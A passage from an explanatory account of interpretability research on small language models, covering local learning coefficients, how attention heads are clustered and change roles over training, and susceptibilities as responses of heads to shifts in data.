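Changing the data, unlike freezing weights, can break the definition's requirement that no setting in some neighbourhood of v₀ has a lower loss. A component that meets this requirement on the training data may not meet it on other data, because training minimises the average loss over all the text, and the best weights for one kind of text may be different.

Suppose half the training text contributes the loss (v − 1)² and the other half (v + 1)². The average is v² + 1, so training ends at v = 0, where the LLC is ½. On the second half alone, the loss falls as v moves from 0 towards −1. Every neighbourhood of 0 therefore contains values of v with lower loss, so the data-refined LLC for that half is undefined.

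Ignoring the requirement would give any component on a slope the same number, whatever it had learned. Wang and colleagues write the volume formula with the absolute difference in loss. Near v = 0, the loss (v + 1)² changes by about 2v, so the settings whose loss is within t of the starting loss fill an interval of length about t, and the exponent is 1. It would also be 1 for a component with a thousand weights, because these settings would form a thin slab across the slope, with a thickness proportional to t.

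The estimator still returns a value in this situation, but it can be negative. Ji and colleagues work this out for the loss ½(v − b)² with the draws centred on v = 0, a distance b from the minimum. Some draws land closer to the minimum than the starting point, so the average loss can be lower than the loss at the start. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the estimate is 0.065 when b = 0, 0.029 when b = 0.1, and negative once b exceeds about 0.13. A low estimate on new data could therefore mean either that the data hardly constrain the component or that the component is poorly adjusted to them.

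The difficulty would disappear if the network already predicted the true next-token probabilities in every context. No change to V could then improve any prediction, so the trained weights would be at a minimum for any selection of those contexts. Language models do not predict this well, so Ji and colleagues change the loss instead. They use the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which is zero at the trained weights and never negative, so every checkpoint is at an exact minimum on every dataset. The resulting coefficient measures how tightly V is constrained by the need to preserve the network's current predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

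Even when the minimum exists, exact coefficients change less with new data than the estimates do. Ji and colleagues show that, with their loss, the exact coefficient stays the same if the new data only change how common the old contexts are, by factors between two positive constants. In the loss pw₁² + (1 − p)w₂², for example, p is the share of the text that depends on w₁. The weight-refined LLC of w₁ is ½ for any positive p, and drops to 0 only when no text depends on w₁. Its estimate at the settings of Wang and colleagues is 0.015 when p is 0.1 and 0.106 when p is 0.9.

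Wang and colleagues interpret the combined refinement as how much information a component holds about patterns in the chosen data. In this example, the estimate rises sevenfold between the two datasets, although the component has learned nothing new and its exact coefficient is constant. The estimate can therefore show which data depend more heavily on a component, even where the exact coefficient cannot.

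## Late 2024: attention heads told apart by how they develop

Wang and colleagues applied the weight-refined LLC to Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, whose sixteen heads had previously shared a single curve. They used the same training run, which had lasted about 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text. They estimated a coefficient for each head at checkpoints throughout the run, which gave them sixteen curves.

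They wanted to know whether heads that do different jobs also develop differently. To find out, they had to identify each head's job without using the LLC.

### Labelling the heads

They ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. From 100,000 samples of training text, they kept the 1,000 token positions where the loss rose most, and noted where the head attended at each one.

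A program then checked every position for four kinds of pattern in a fixed order. The first was induction, where the next token completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If that failed, the program checked for a Dyck pattern, where the next token closes something that an earlier token opened. The name comes from the Dyck languages of correctly nested brackets, but Wang and colleagues also counted quotation marks and word pairs such as "neither" and "nor". The program then checked for skip n-grams, which are common sequences with gaps, such as "prevent ... from", and finally for n-grams, which have no gaps. Each head got the label of the pattern that fitted the largest share of its positions, even if that was below half. The researchers also read examples themselves.

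| Type | Heads | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attend to the token just before the current one |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | attend to what followed an earlier copy of the current token |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 and 1:0 to 1:5 | help to predict common sequences, including Dyck patterns |

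The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero, so heads 0:1 and 0:4 are the heads described earlier as heads 2 and 5 of the first layer.

Some labels have much better support than others. Dyck patterns fit 98 percent of the positions for head 1:5, which matches brackets, but only 43 percent for head 1:3. In the ICLR version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, induction patterns fit 86 percent of the positions for head 0:1 at the final checkpoint. That makes sense for a previous-token head, because induction heads depend on its output. For head 0:7, the program recognised Dyck patterns at only 23 percent of positions, but the researchers found by hand that it had missed many others. "Multigram" is partly a remainder category, because it includes every head that did not fit the other three types. The researchers also say they do not fully understand what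 the current-token head does.

### Grouping the curves

The curves look similar early in training, then diverge. Heads with the same label tend to have curves of similar height and shape, with peaks and dips at similar times. To check this impression, Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the curves, without giving them the labels.

The main results use K-means, which treats each curve as a point whose coordinates are the curve's values at each checkpoint. The researcher picks the number of clusters, c. The algorithm places c centres, assigns each curve to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its curves. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The other algorithms were a version of K-means that can stretch the time axis to match two curves, a version that compares shapes regardless of height, and a method that starts with each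 head in its own group and merges similar groups.

In the second layer, the results were very consistent. Clustering the heads into two groups separated the induction heads from the six multigram heads, and using four groups also split the multigram heads into three pairs. One pair was 1:3 and 1:5, the only two heads in that layer with a Dyck label. The other pairs were 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, and the researchers found no obvious difference in behaviour between these two pairs.

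In the first layer, the clusters matched the head types less closely. With two clusters, multigram head 0:0 was grouped with the current-token head and the previous-token heads rather than with the other four multigram heads. With three clusters, either 0:0 or the current-token head left this group, depending on the algorithm. Head 0:7 was the next to separate. Wang and colleagues write in their main text that the clusters coincide with the types, which is true of the second layer but slightly overstated for the first, because 0:0 does not end up with the other multigram heads.

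The algorithms may have been right about 0:0. At step 8,500 this head attended to the spaces between earlier words, and it only later became an ordinary multigram head. The labels describe heads at the end of training, while the curves cover all of training, so heads with the same label can reasonably have different curves. But this makes the test less strict, because a mismatch can be counted as a discovery instead of an error. The early attention pattern of 0:0 is independent evidence that its history was unusual, but no comparable evidence supports separating 1:1 and 1:2 from 1:0 and 1:4.

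In the second layer, there are 28 ways to divide the eight heads into a pair and a group of six, so a random division would pick out the induction heads about 4 percent of the time. The match is somewhat weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves. They chose three and four for the first layer, and two and four for the second.

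Wang and colleagues also tried three standard scores of cluster quality, which compare distances within clusters to distances between them, but the scores did not help. They blame the small sample of eight curves per layer and the scores' use of straight-line distance, when shape seemed to matter more. So they had no independent way to decide how many types of curve there were.

For each head, Wang and colleagues gave the algorithms a curve measured on the Pile joined to another measured on GitHub code, so the input was also not purely weight-refined. The coarse groups probably do not depend on the code, because the shape-comparing algorithm worked best on the Pile curves alone, although it did worse at the finer divisions among the second layer's multigram heads. Rescaling the curves to a common height and spread before clustering made little difference.

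### Final values and memorisation

In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads "confidently" without seeing how the coefficients changed over training. The published version drops the word "confidently", which makes the claim firmer.

A head's final coefficient measures only how simple or complex it is, so heads with unrelated jobs can have similar values. In the second layer, induction heads and bracket-matching heads both tend to finish low, because a short rule describes either job. The final coefficient can also hide differences between heads of the same type. The two induction heads finish with nearly identical coefficients on the Pile, and differ clearly only when measured on code. A curve of the coefficient over training also shows when it peaks and dips, which researchers can compare even if the absolute size of the estimates is wrong. However,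 plotting the curve requires checkpoints from the whole of training, which developers of large models often do not release.

Multigram heads with a higher final coefficient tend to have memorised more multigrams. Wang and colleagues counted the different Dyck patterns, skip n-grams and n-grams among the 1,000 positions where ablating a head raised the loss most. Of the six multigram heads in the second layer, the bracket-matching head 1:5 has the lowest count, and head 1:0, which handles prices, numbers and phrases like "year-ago", has the highest.

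This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of information, since a long list of unrelated phrases takes more bits to specify than a rule for closing brackets. But the count measures how varied a head's 1,000 most affected positions are, and a head could have memorised many more sequences than appear there. The correlation also comes from only eleven heads in one network. Hoogland told Filan about a similar result for another kind of task. In a hackathon project, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob varied the size of the task that a network had to memorise, and Hoogland described the correlation between that size and the learning coefficient as very clean.

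### Three more training runs

Wang and colleagues then trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting points. They sorted the new heads using the shape-based clusters from the original run, without fitting new ones. This is a better test than the first clustering because they could not adjust the number of clusters to suit the new curves.

| Run | Current-token | Previous-token | Induction | Reported misassignments |
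|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 | clusters fitted to this run |
| 2 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 | a previous-token head grouped as current-token |
| 3 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 | current-token head not separated from the others |
| 4 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 | none mentioned |

Every run produced one current-token head, one or two previous-token heads, and one or two induction heads. The rest appeared to be multigram heads. The original clusters mostly carried over, even though the special heads were in different positions and varied in number. Both reported failures involve the current-token head, the only one of its type in each run. In run 2, the error appeared when the first layer was split into three clusters.

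The whole-network curve was less repeatable. In some runs the whole network's LLC never fell, so there was no stage LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs. Yet the LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run. Presumably, changes elsewhere in the network sometimes hid this fall in the whole-network LLC. The consistent fall in the heads' LLCs is good evidence for measuring components separately, because the whole-network curve could miss it.

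### Curvature as a rival measure

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Its trace, the sum of the curvatures over all directions, is a more familiar measure than the LLC. Wang and colleagues estimated it for each head with a standard identity:

trace of H = average of vᵀHv

Here H is the Hessian and v is a list of random entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimate averages over 50 such lists and uses 100 samples of text. Estimating the trace takes about as much compute as estimating the LLC, but needs much less tuning.

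For the whole network, the trace showed the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but not the LM2–LM3 boundary. After LM4 it kept rising, while the LLC mostly levelled off. In the first layer, it distinguished individual heads fairly well. The current-token head stood out by the size of its trace, and the multigram heads shared a peak around the end of LM2 or LM3. In the second layer, induction head 1:7 peaked later than the others, but 1:6 could have been mistaken for a multigram head. Several curves had noisy plateaus where the LLC had clear peaks, so it was hard to tell when changes had happened. On code, the traces were too noisy to interpret.

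The formula for quadratic losses from Ji and colleagues, introduced earlier, helps explain both the overlap and the differences. At Wang and colleagues' settings, a direction with a small curvature h adds about 0.075h to the LLC estimate, which is proportional to the h it adds to the trace, while the contribution of a steep direction levels off at ½. A single direction with curvature 5,000 adds as much to the trace as 10,000 directions with curvature 0.5, but it adds only ½ to the LLC estimate, whereas the 10,000 shallow directions add about 350. A few steep directions can therefore dominate the trace, which may be why the trace was noisier and kept rising. But because the levelling-off is itself a function of curvature, someone who knew all the curvatures of a head could get the same benefit from the formula without sampling.

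The rank of the Hessian, which counts the directions with nonzero curvature, is more closely connected to the theory because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. Measuring the rank in practice requires a threshold below which curvatures count as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and a moving one at 7 percent of the largest curvature. The two thresholds gave conflicting results, and neither set of results followed the known stages of training. Wang and colleagues called this inconclusive and did not measure the rank of individual heads.

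That caution seems right, because by Ji and colleagues' formula a direction with curvature 100 already adds 94 percent of its maximum to the LLC estimate, yet the fixed threshold excludes it. The rank and the LLC were therefore based on very different sets of directions, and a lower threshold might have given a more useful curve.

### Ablation as a rival measure

Wang and colleagues also ablated every head throughout training, replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on a different piece of text (resampling). They scored each ablation by how much the loss rose.

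These scores distinguished many of the same heads. They rose during LM4 for the previous-token heads and for induction head 1:7. For the current-token head, they rose from late in LM2 to a peak in LM4 and then fell, most clearly with resampling. The three methods mostly produced curves of the same shape. The main exception was head 1:3, whose scores peaked between LM2 and LM3 only when the researchers used zeros. Resampling separated the types best, but the margin was small enough that the researchers used averages for most of their other experiments.

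Ablation was better at singling out head 0:0, whose ablation scores were much higher than those of the other multigram heads in its layer for most of training and followed a different path until LM5. Wang and colleagues thought the head's LLC curve looked like those of the other multigram heads, only higher, and credited the LLC with showing what the head would become. But the clustering algorithms had separated 0:0 from them, so this advantage depends on whether one judges by eye or by algorithm. Induction head 1:6 and the current-token head were easier to tell from the others by LLC than by ablation.

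At the end of training, resampling scores rank the heads in almost the same order as the LLC, and the Hessian trace gives a similar order. Some agreement is unsurprising, because LLC estimates, unlike the exact coefficient, depend partly on steepness. But the agreement weakens the case that the LLC is specially suited to measuring memorisation, because resampling scores should track the number of multigrams nearly as well.

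Resampling also takes much less computation. It needs only forward passes through the network, while the LLC took 800 draws per head at every checkpoint. The LLC's main advantage was a clearer picture of development, with peaks that were easier to date and a better separation of two particular heads. The comparison is uneven, though, because Wang and colleagues ran the clustering algorithms on the LLC curves and judged the other measures by eye. Hoogland told Filan that he thought several other techniques could also cluster the heads.

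Timaeus, the research organisation where four of the five authors worked, lists the paper among those that verified basic predictions of singular learning theory. The clustering is decent evidence that component LLCs are useful measurements, but weaker evidence for the theory, because ablation, which has no connection to the theory, also separates many of the same heads.

It also remained unclear how much of each head's curve came from ordinary curvature. Ji and colleagues argue that answering this requires computing the LLC estimate and the Fisher information together, which they did for individual components in 2026. Wang and colleagues had measured the trace of the Fisher information only for the whole network, where it resembled a noisier Hessian trace.

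## Late 2024: which data shape which heads, and roles that move

The curves on the Pile show that heads develop differently, but reveal little about which text each head learns from. So Wang and colleagues used the data-refined LLC to measure the same network on other datasets.

### Two induction heads on code

For the network as a whole, the curve on Wikipedia articles, simple stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages was roughly the Pile curve shifted up or down, but the curve on GitHub code showed the development of induction much more strongly. Code constantly repeats variable names and syntax, so copying from earlier text is especially useful there.

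Wang and colleagues expected individual induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on the Pile, and heads that had memorised phrases rare in code to have lower ones. Both predictions were correct. The increase is the more reliable result, because an estimate can also fall when a head's weights fit the new data poorly, as in the earlier example with the loss ½(v − b)².

At the end of training, the LLCs of the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, differ clearly only when measured on code. Head 1:6 has the higher value there, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it handles the kinds of repetition found in code. They ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, and to be more syntactic than those for 1:7.

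This modestly supports their reading, since it is a judgement about selected examples and not a count. Wang and colleagues also suggest that code may have strongly influenced how 1:6 developed, but testing that would require a second training run without the code. If GitHub code only makes some of the training contexts more common, then by Ji and colleagues' argument the exact coefficients shouldn't change. The split would then reflect how steeply the loss on code rises when each head's weights move, which is still a sign of which head matters more for code. A whole dataset is a coarse probe, though, and susceptibilities, a later measure, work with individual examples.

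On code, the curve for 1:6 reaches its inflection point and peak several thousand steps after the curve for 1:7, which suggests that 1:6 formed later. Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating one head at each checkpoint and measuring how well the model still used earlier text, using the comparison of 50th and 500th tokens described earlier. With 1:7 ablated, any improvement due to induction has to come from 1:6, so its timing shows when 1:6 formed. The improvement coincided with the peak for 1:6 on code, and ablating 1:6 gave the matching result for 1:7. When they measured both heads as one component, the coefficient reached its turning point just as the intact model stopped improving.

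This is better evidence than the punctuation examples, because the ablation test doesn't use the LLC and could easily have given different dates. It also shows that the data refinement can distinguish two heads with the same label, which formed at different times and seem to process different kinds of text.

### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues next used the one-layer transformer mentioned earlier in place of a dataset. A single attention head can predict a simple skip n-gram, but more complicated patterns may require combining heads from both layers. The two-layer network behaves much like a one-layer transformer until about stage LM3, when the two diverge. Wang and colleagues reasoned that any such combination would probably begin around then, and that it might displace the simpler multigrams that heads had already stored.

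To look for this, they measured how tightly each head's weights are constrained by having to match the one-layer model's predictions. They interpret the result as a measure of the information the head holds about simple multigrams.

Early in training, these coefficients resembled the ordinary ones. Around LM3, they began to fall for the layer 0 multigram heads while still rising for those in layer 1. The layer 1 coefficients also began to fall in LM5, but by much less. The coefficients of the previous-token, current-token and induction heads also fell a lot relative to their ordinary coefficients. These heads had helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had other roles by the end of training, which explains the fall. The fall for the layer 0 multigram heads was surprising, because ablation indicated that they predicted multigrams throughout training.

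The estimates can also fall when a head has forgotten nothing, because the two-layer network's weights suit the comparison badly once the network predicts text better than the one-layer model. This would explain a general decline better than it would explain why layer 0 fell first, but it means that the coefficients could only be used as hints about where to look.

Head 1:5 closes brackets. Ablating head 0:7 at the end of training harms the same kinds of prediction, but ablating it at step 8,500 harmed quite different multigrams. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that 0:7 had switched from making its own predictions to passing information forward to heads in layer 1, including 1:5.

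They tested this with path patching, which measures the effect of one part of a network through one chosen route:

1. Ablate the multigram heads in layer 0 and save the output that 1:5 then produces.
2. Run the network again with nothing ablated, but replace 1:5's output with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the loss rises.

In the second run, the layer 0 heads work normally in every other respect, so any damage must have come through 1:5. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, the loss began to rise around the time Wang and colleagues expected the change of role. On sentences without nesting, the procedure did some harm during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of LM5. Head 1:5 can evidently close a simple pair of brackets by itself but needs layer 0 for nested ones. But Wang and colleagues ablated all the layer 0 multigram heads together, so the test doesn't show how much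 of the help comes from 0:7.

The weights gave further evidence. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it can see. The K-composition score measures how far a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head writes:

K-composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ )

Here W_OV is the earlier head's matrix for turning what it reads into what it writes, W_QK is the later head's matrix for comparing queries with keys, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys don't depend on anything the earlier head writes. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose again during LM4. Each layer 0 head's scores with the different layer 1 multigram heads also moved closely together. Wang and colleagues call this interaction the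 multigram circuit. As far as they know, nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

Hoogland gave Filan a similar account. He said the LLC result, that information might be moving between layers, "can set you off", but that the group still relied on ablations to verify the cooperation. The LLC had pointed to a group of heads and a period of training, but it could not have shown that the heads work on brackets or that information passes from one layer to the other. Hoogland also called the circuit just as fundamental as the induction circuit. That seems premature, since Wang and colleagues report coefficient curves but no path patching for the three extra training runs, and Hoogland said the group did not yet fully understand the model.

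### Jobs that move between heads

By repeating the ablations at step 8,500 and at the end of training, Wang and colleagues found several predictions that had changed hands.

| Prediction | Head at step 8,500 | Head at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "ago" after a time span, as in "years ago" | 0:0 | 1:0 |
| "ago" as the end of a word, as in "Santiago" | 0:0 | 0:0 |
| "an" to finish "than", as in "more ... than" | 0:7 | 1:1 |
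| the ends of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation" | 0:7 | no longer prominent in 0:7 |

Head 1:0 showed no sign of involvement with "ago" at the earlier checkpoint. The two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, also seem to have started as simple n-gram heads. The evidence is strongest where a second head visibly took over. The procedure lists only the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsen most when a head is ablated. "Transformation" could therefore have dropped off the list for 0:7 because ablation now worsens bracket predictions more, even if the head still helps predict both.

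Heads that change roles during training are a serious obstacle to localisation. The coefficient curve for head 0:7 follows the same weights throughout training, but those weights store word endings early on and support bracket-matching later. If the head forgets one thing while learning another of similar complexity, the curve can stay level. A fall may mean that the network has lost something, found a simpler way to do it, or moved it to another head. Measuring on well-chosen data helps, as the one-layer reference did, but only if researchers already suspect what is moving.

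Researchers could instead track a role by measuring whichever head performs it at each checkpoint. They would need another method to identify that head, and the resulting curve would combine coefficients from different sets of weights, so a jump might reflect only a change of head.

### What stays the same when heads change

Heads also switch roles in larger networks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens and has 154 public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the team searched for a circuit, the smallest set of heads, MLPs and connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance on the task.

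In Pythia-160M, head 4:6 began copying names into the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5:9, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11:0 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that networks may repair themselves when a component changes, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

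They then asked whether the model's method for indirect object identification had changed along with the heads. In this task, the model reads that Ann and Ben went out and that Ben gave a drink to someone, and should predict "Ann". At the end of training, Pythia-160M does this in three steps. Induction heads detect the repeated name. Other heads use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name. A last group copies the remaining name or makes the repeated one less likely.

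For each step, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to calculate how much of the effect of all the heads that could have contributed came from the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step. They stayed stable after the circuit formed, with no sharp change when individual heads gained or lost a role. Larger models gave similar results, with small differences in the types of head involved.

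So the types of head and the connections between them lasted longer than the roles of particular heads. Tigges and colleagues tested this for only one of their four tasks and warn that harder tasks, with more possible solutions, may behave differently. Their measure also starts from the method found at the end of training, so it would not identify a second method that accounted for the rest of the model's performance. The circuits of larger models tended to keep more of their parts between checkpoints, which is encouraging for measurements of fixed heads. But the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name could change substantially even late in training.

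### Later studies of heads across checkpoints

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a one-way change of role among attention heads. They studied induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models. A function-vector head produces a compact summary of a task, such as translating words, from examples in the prompt. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

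At the end of training, induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent on both scores. Yet many function-vector heads started as induction heads, with their induction scores falling as their function-vector scores rose. Labelling these heads only at the end of training would miss their earlier role. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse change, and they speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

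In *Time Course MechInterp*, a 2025 study of how components and knowledge evolve in language models, the number of active heads grew during training from 113 to 423, or from about 11 to 41 percent of all heads. Heads often switched from inactive to specialised and back again, while heads with general roles were more stable.

One way to handle such changes is to choose a head by its final job and trace it backwards. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this for a head that ends up attending to the second mention of an item in the prompt. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head gave that mention 0.9 percent of its attention at step 2,000, 85 percent at step 3,000 and 93 percent at the end. This method dates quite precisely when the head took on its final job, but it cannot show whether another head did the job earlier. A coefficient curve for a fixed head has the same limitation.

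Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for such predecessors in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They tracked how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The guard near the doctors", in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They scored heads on necessity and sufficiency. A head's necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when they replace the head's output with its average. Its sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they insert the head's output from the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural.

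Pythia-1B had reached 99 percent accuracy on the task by step 2,000 and finished training at 95 percent. At first, heads 15:7 and 15:2 carried nearly all the information about the subject. By step 18,000, head 13:7 had become the most important, and it remained so until training ended at step 143,000. None of the models Yao and colleagues examined had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000.

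The neurons that feed these heads were more stable. Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position and counted how many they needed for at least half of the effect by both measures. In Pythia-1B they needed 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training. The count rose again to 41 at step 50,000, so the circuit did not shrink steadily. These counts are rough because the researchers interpolated between powers of two.

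To find which head each neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activity, then repeated the change while holding one head's input from that neuron's position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the leading neurons worked mainly through head 15:7. Many then used both 15:7 and 13:7, and by the end most worked through 13:7, so the network had kept much of the mechanism but changed which head carried the signal.

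This kind of handover would be hard to detect from coefficients measured separately for each head. During the overlap, the two heads may be redundant, like the weights in the loss (u + v)². Separate curves might then show one head developing and another declining, without showing that both had carried the same information. A joint measurement could reveal the overlap, but someone would first have to suspect that the heads form a pair.

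### Following features instead of heads

Other researchers follow features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognisable patterns in the text. A sparse autoencoder finds them by learning a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers who fit a separate dictionary to every checkpoint have to match features between dictionaries. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that it is easy to match them wrongly, because dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features.

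A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. In the version used in *Learning to Read Out*, each feature has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint, but a separate direction and strength for each checkpoint. A feature can therefore appear, change direction or fade during training and still be identified as the same feature, regardless of which heads produce it.

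*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the method to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Early features often respond to particular tokens, while later ones respond to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continues after accuracy has levelled off. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training, where more of the dictionary also went unused. The method therefore works less well over long spans of training, when roles have the most time to move.

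The weight-refined LLC also can't be applied directly to features, because it needs a chosen set of weights and many heads and MLPs may help produce a single feature.

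## 2025 and 2026: measuring how components respond to data

A weight-refined LLC measures how much the loss constrains a head, but it doesn't identify which patterns in the text the head deals with, or whether the head makes a continuation more or less likely. Measuring it on a different dataset, such as GitHub code, helps a little, but the result still covers the whole dataset rather than particular patterns in it.

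In *Structural Inference* (April 2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues proposed measuring how each head responds to a small shift in the data distribution. They called this response a susceptibility, the physics term for how strongly a material magnetises in a weak external field. Here the data shift plays the role of the field, and it can be as specific as one token in one context.

### From a change in the data to a covariance

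Let q be the training distribution and q′ another distribution, such as legal text. Replace a small fraction h of q with q′. The loss is an average over the data, so the loss on the mixture is

L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w)

where L′ is the loss on q′ and ΔL = L′ − L. The local posterior changes with the loss. If φ(w) is any quantity that depends on the weights, called an observable, its average over the new posterior is

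⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_h(w)) g(w) dw / ∫ exp(−nβ L_h(w)) g(w) dw

where g(w) is the pull towards the trained weights. Raising h takes probability away from weight settings that do badly on the new text and gives it to settings that do well. To find the rate at which the average moves, differentiate at h = 0. The numerator contributes −nβ⟨φ ΔL⟩ and the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩, so

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ ( ⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ) = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

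Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). The covariance uses only the original posterior, so researchers can use the same draws to predict the response to every choice of q′, without sampling or training on the new data.

The change in the data does not have to be a mixture. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), each example is an arrangement of occupied and empty sites, and h controls how often sites are occupied. The response is again a covariance.

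For language models, the most useful q′ puts all its probability on one token y in one context x. Then ΔL is that token's loss minus the average loss, and χ is a per-token susceptibility. The susceptibility to a dataset is the average of its per-token values. Baker and colleagues checked this by comparing these averages with susceptibilities measured by mixing in 10 percent of each dataset. The theory predicts a ratio of 10, and the fitted ratio was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

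### The observable for one head

To measure a single component C, Baker and colleagues use the observable

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u₀) [ L(w) − L(w₀) ]

As before, u stands for the weights outside C, and u₀ for their trained values. The Dirac delta δ restricts the average to settings where u = u₀, which gives the average rise in loss when only the component's weights vary. Multiplying this rise by nβ gives the estimate of the weight-refined LLC, apart from a constant that the delta introduces. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) also leaves this constant out of its estimates. The constant is the same for every token, so leaving it out doesn't affect comparisons between one head's responses to different tokens.

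The susceptibility can be nonzero even when the LLC doesn't change, although Baker and colleagues describe it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. For example, a network with one weight v and loss v² has an LLC of ½, and mixing in any amount of text with loss 3v² leaves it at ½ because the loss is still a single square. The susceptibility is −1/(nβ)², because the new text keeps v closer to zero and so lowers the average of the original loss. An LLC estimate on the mixed data would also measure the new loss instead of the original, which cancels this effect. A head can therefore respond strongly to a token that would leave its exact LLC unchanged.

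### What the sign means

Suppose an induction head is processing a text that has already mentioned "Ada Okafor" and has just reached "Ada" again. The table gives three invented draws from the posterior, in which only this head's weights vary. The last three columns show each token's loss minus the average loss.

| Draw | Rise in average loss | "Okafor" | "Lovelace" | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
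| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.020 | +0.013 | 0 |

The changes that raise the average loss most also make "Okafor" less likely, so the loss on "Okafor" has a positive covariance with the average loss, and its susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues say that the head expresses this continuation. The same changes make "Lovelace" more likely, so its susceptibility is positive, which Baker and colleagues call suppression. The head may be lowering the probability of "Lovelace" directly or just predicting something else.

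A positive value does not always mean suppression, however. Exact per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training data, so a head with negative values on some tokens must have positive values on others. Suppose the loss is v² on half the tokens, where v is the head's weight, and u² on the other half, where u belongs to the rest of the network. With nβ = 1, no pull and the constant omitted, the definition gives −¾ for the tokens that depend on v and +¾ for the tokens that depend on u, even though the head does not affect the loss on the latter.

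The choice of zero point doesn't fully explain this. In the same example, a very rare token whose loss depends on neither weight has a susceptibility of +¼. Tokens that depend on u score higher because adding more of them concentrates the posterior around u₀, the only point where the delta is nonzero. A positive value can therefore mean that other parts of the network handle a token, or that this head works against it.

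### The induction circuit as a pattern across heads

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer model with sixteen heads that Hoogland and colleagues had trained. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, most of which were subsets of the Pile, and estimated every head's susceptibility to every token. This gave a table called the response matrix, with one row per token and one column per head.

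The researchers analysed each layer separately with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the combination of columns along which the rows vary most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each principal component (PC) gives every token a score and every head a weight, called a loading. To interpret the scores, they counted how often six kinds of token, such as word endings and closing brackets, appeared among the tokens with extreme scores.

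| | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Contrast between tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | all heads alike |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | word endings against induction patterns | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest |
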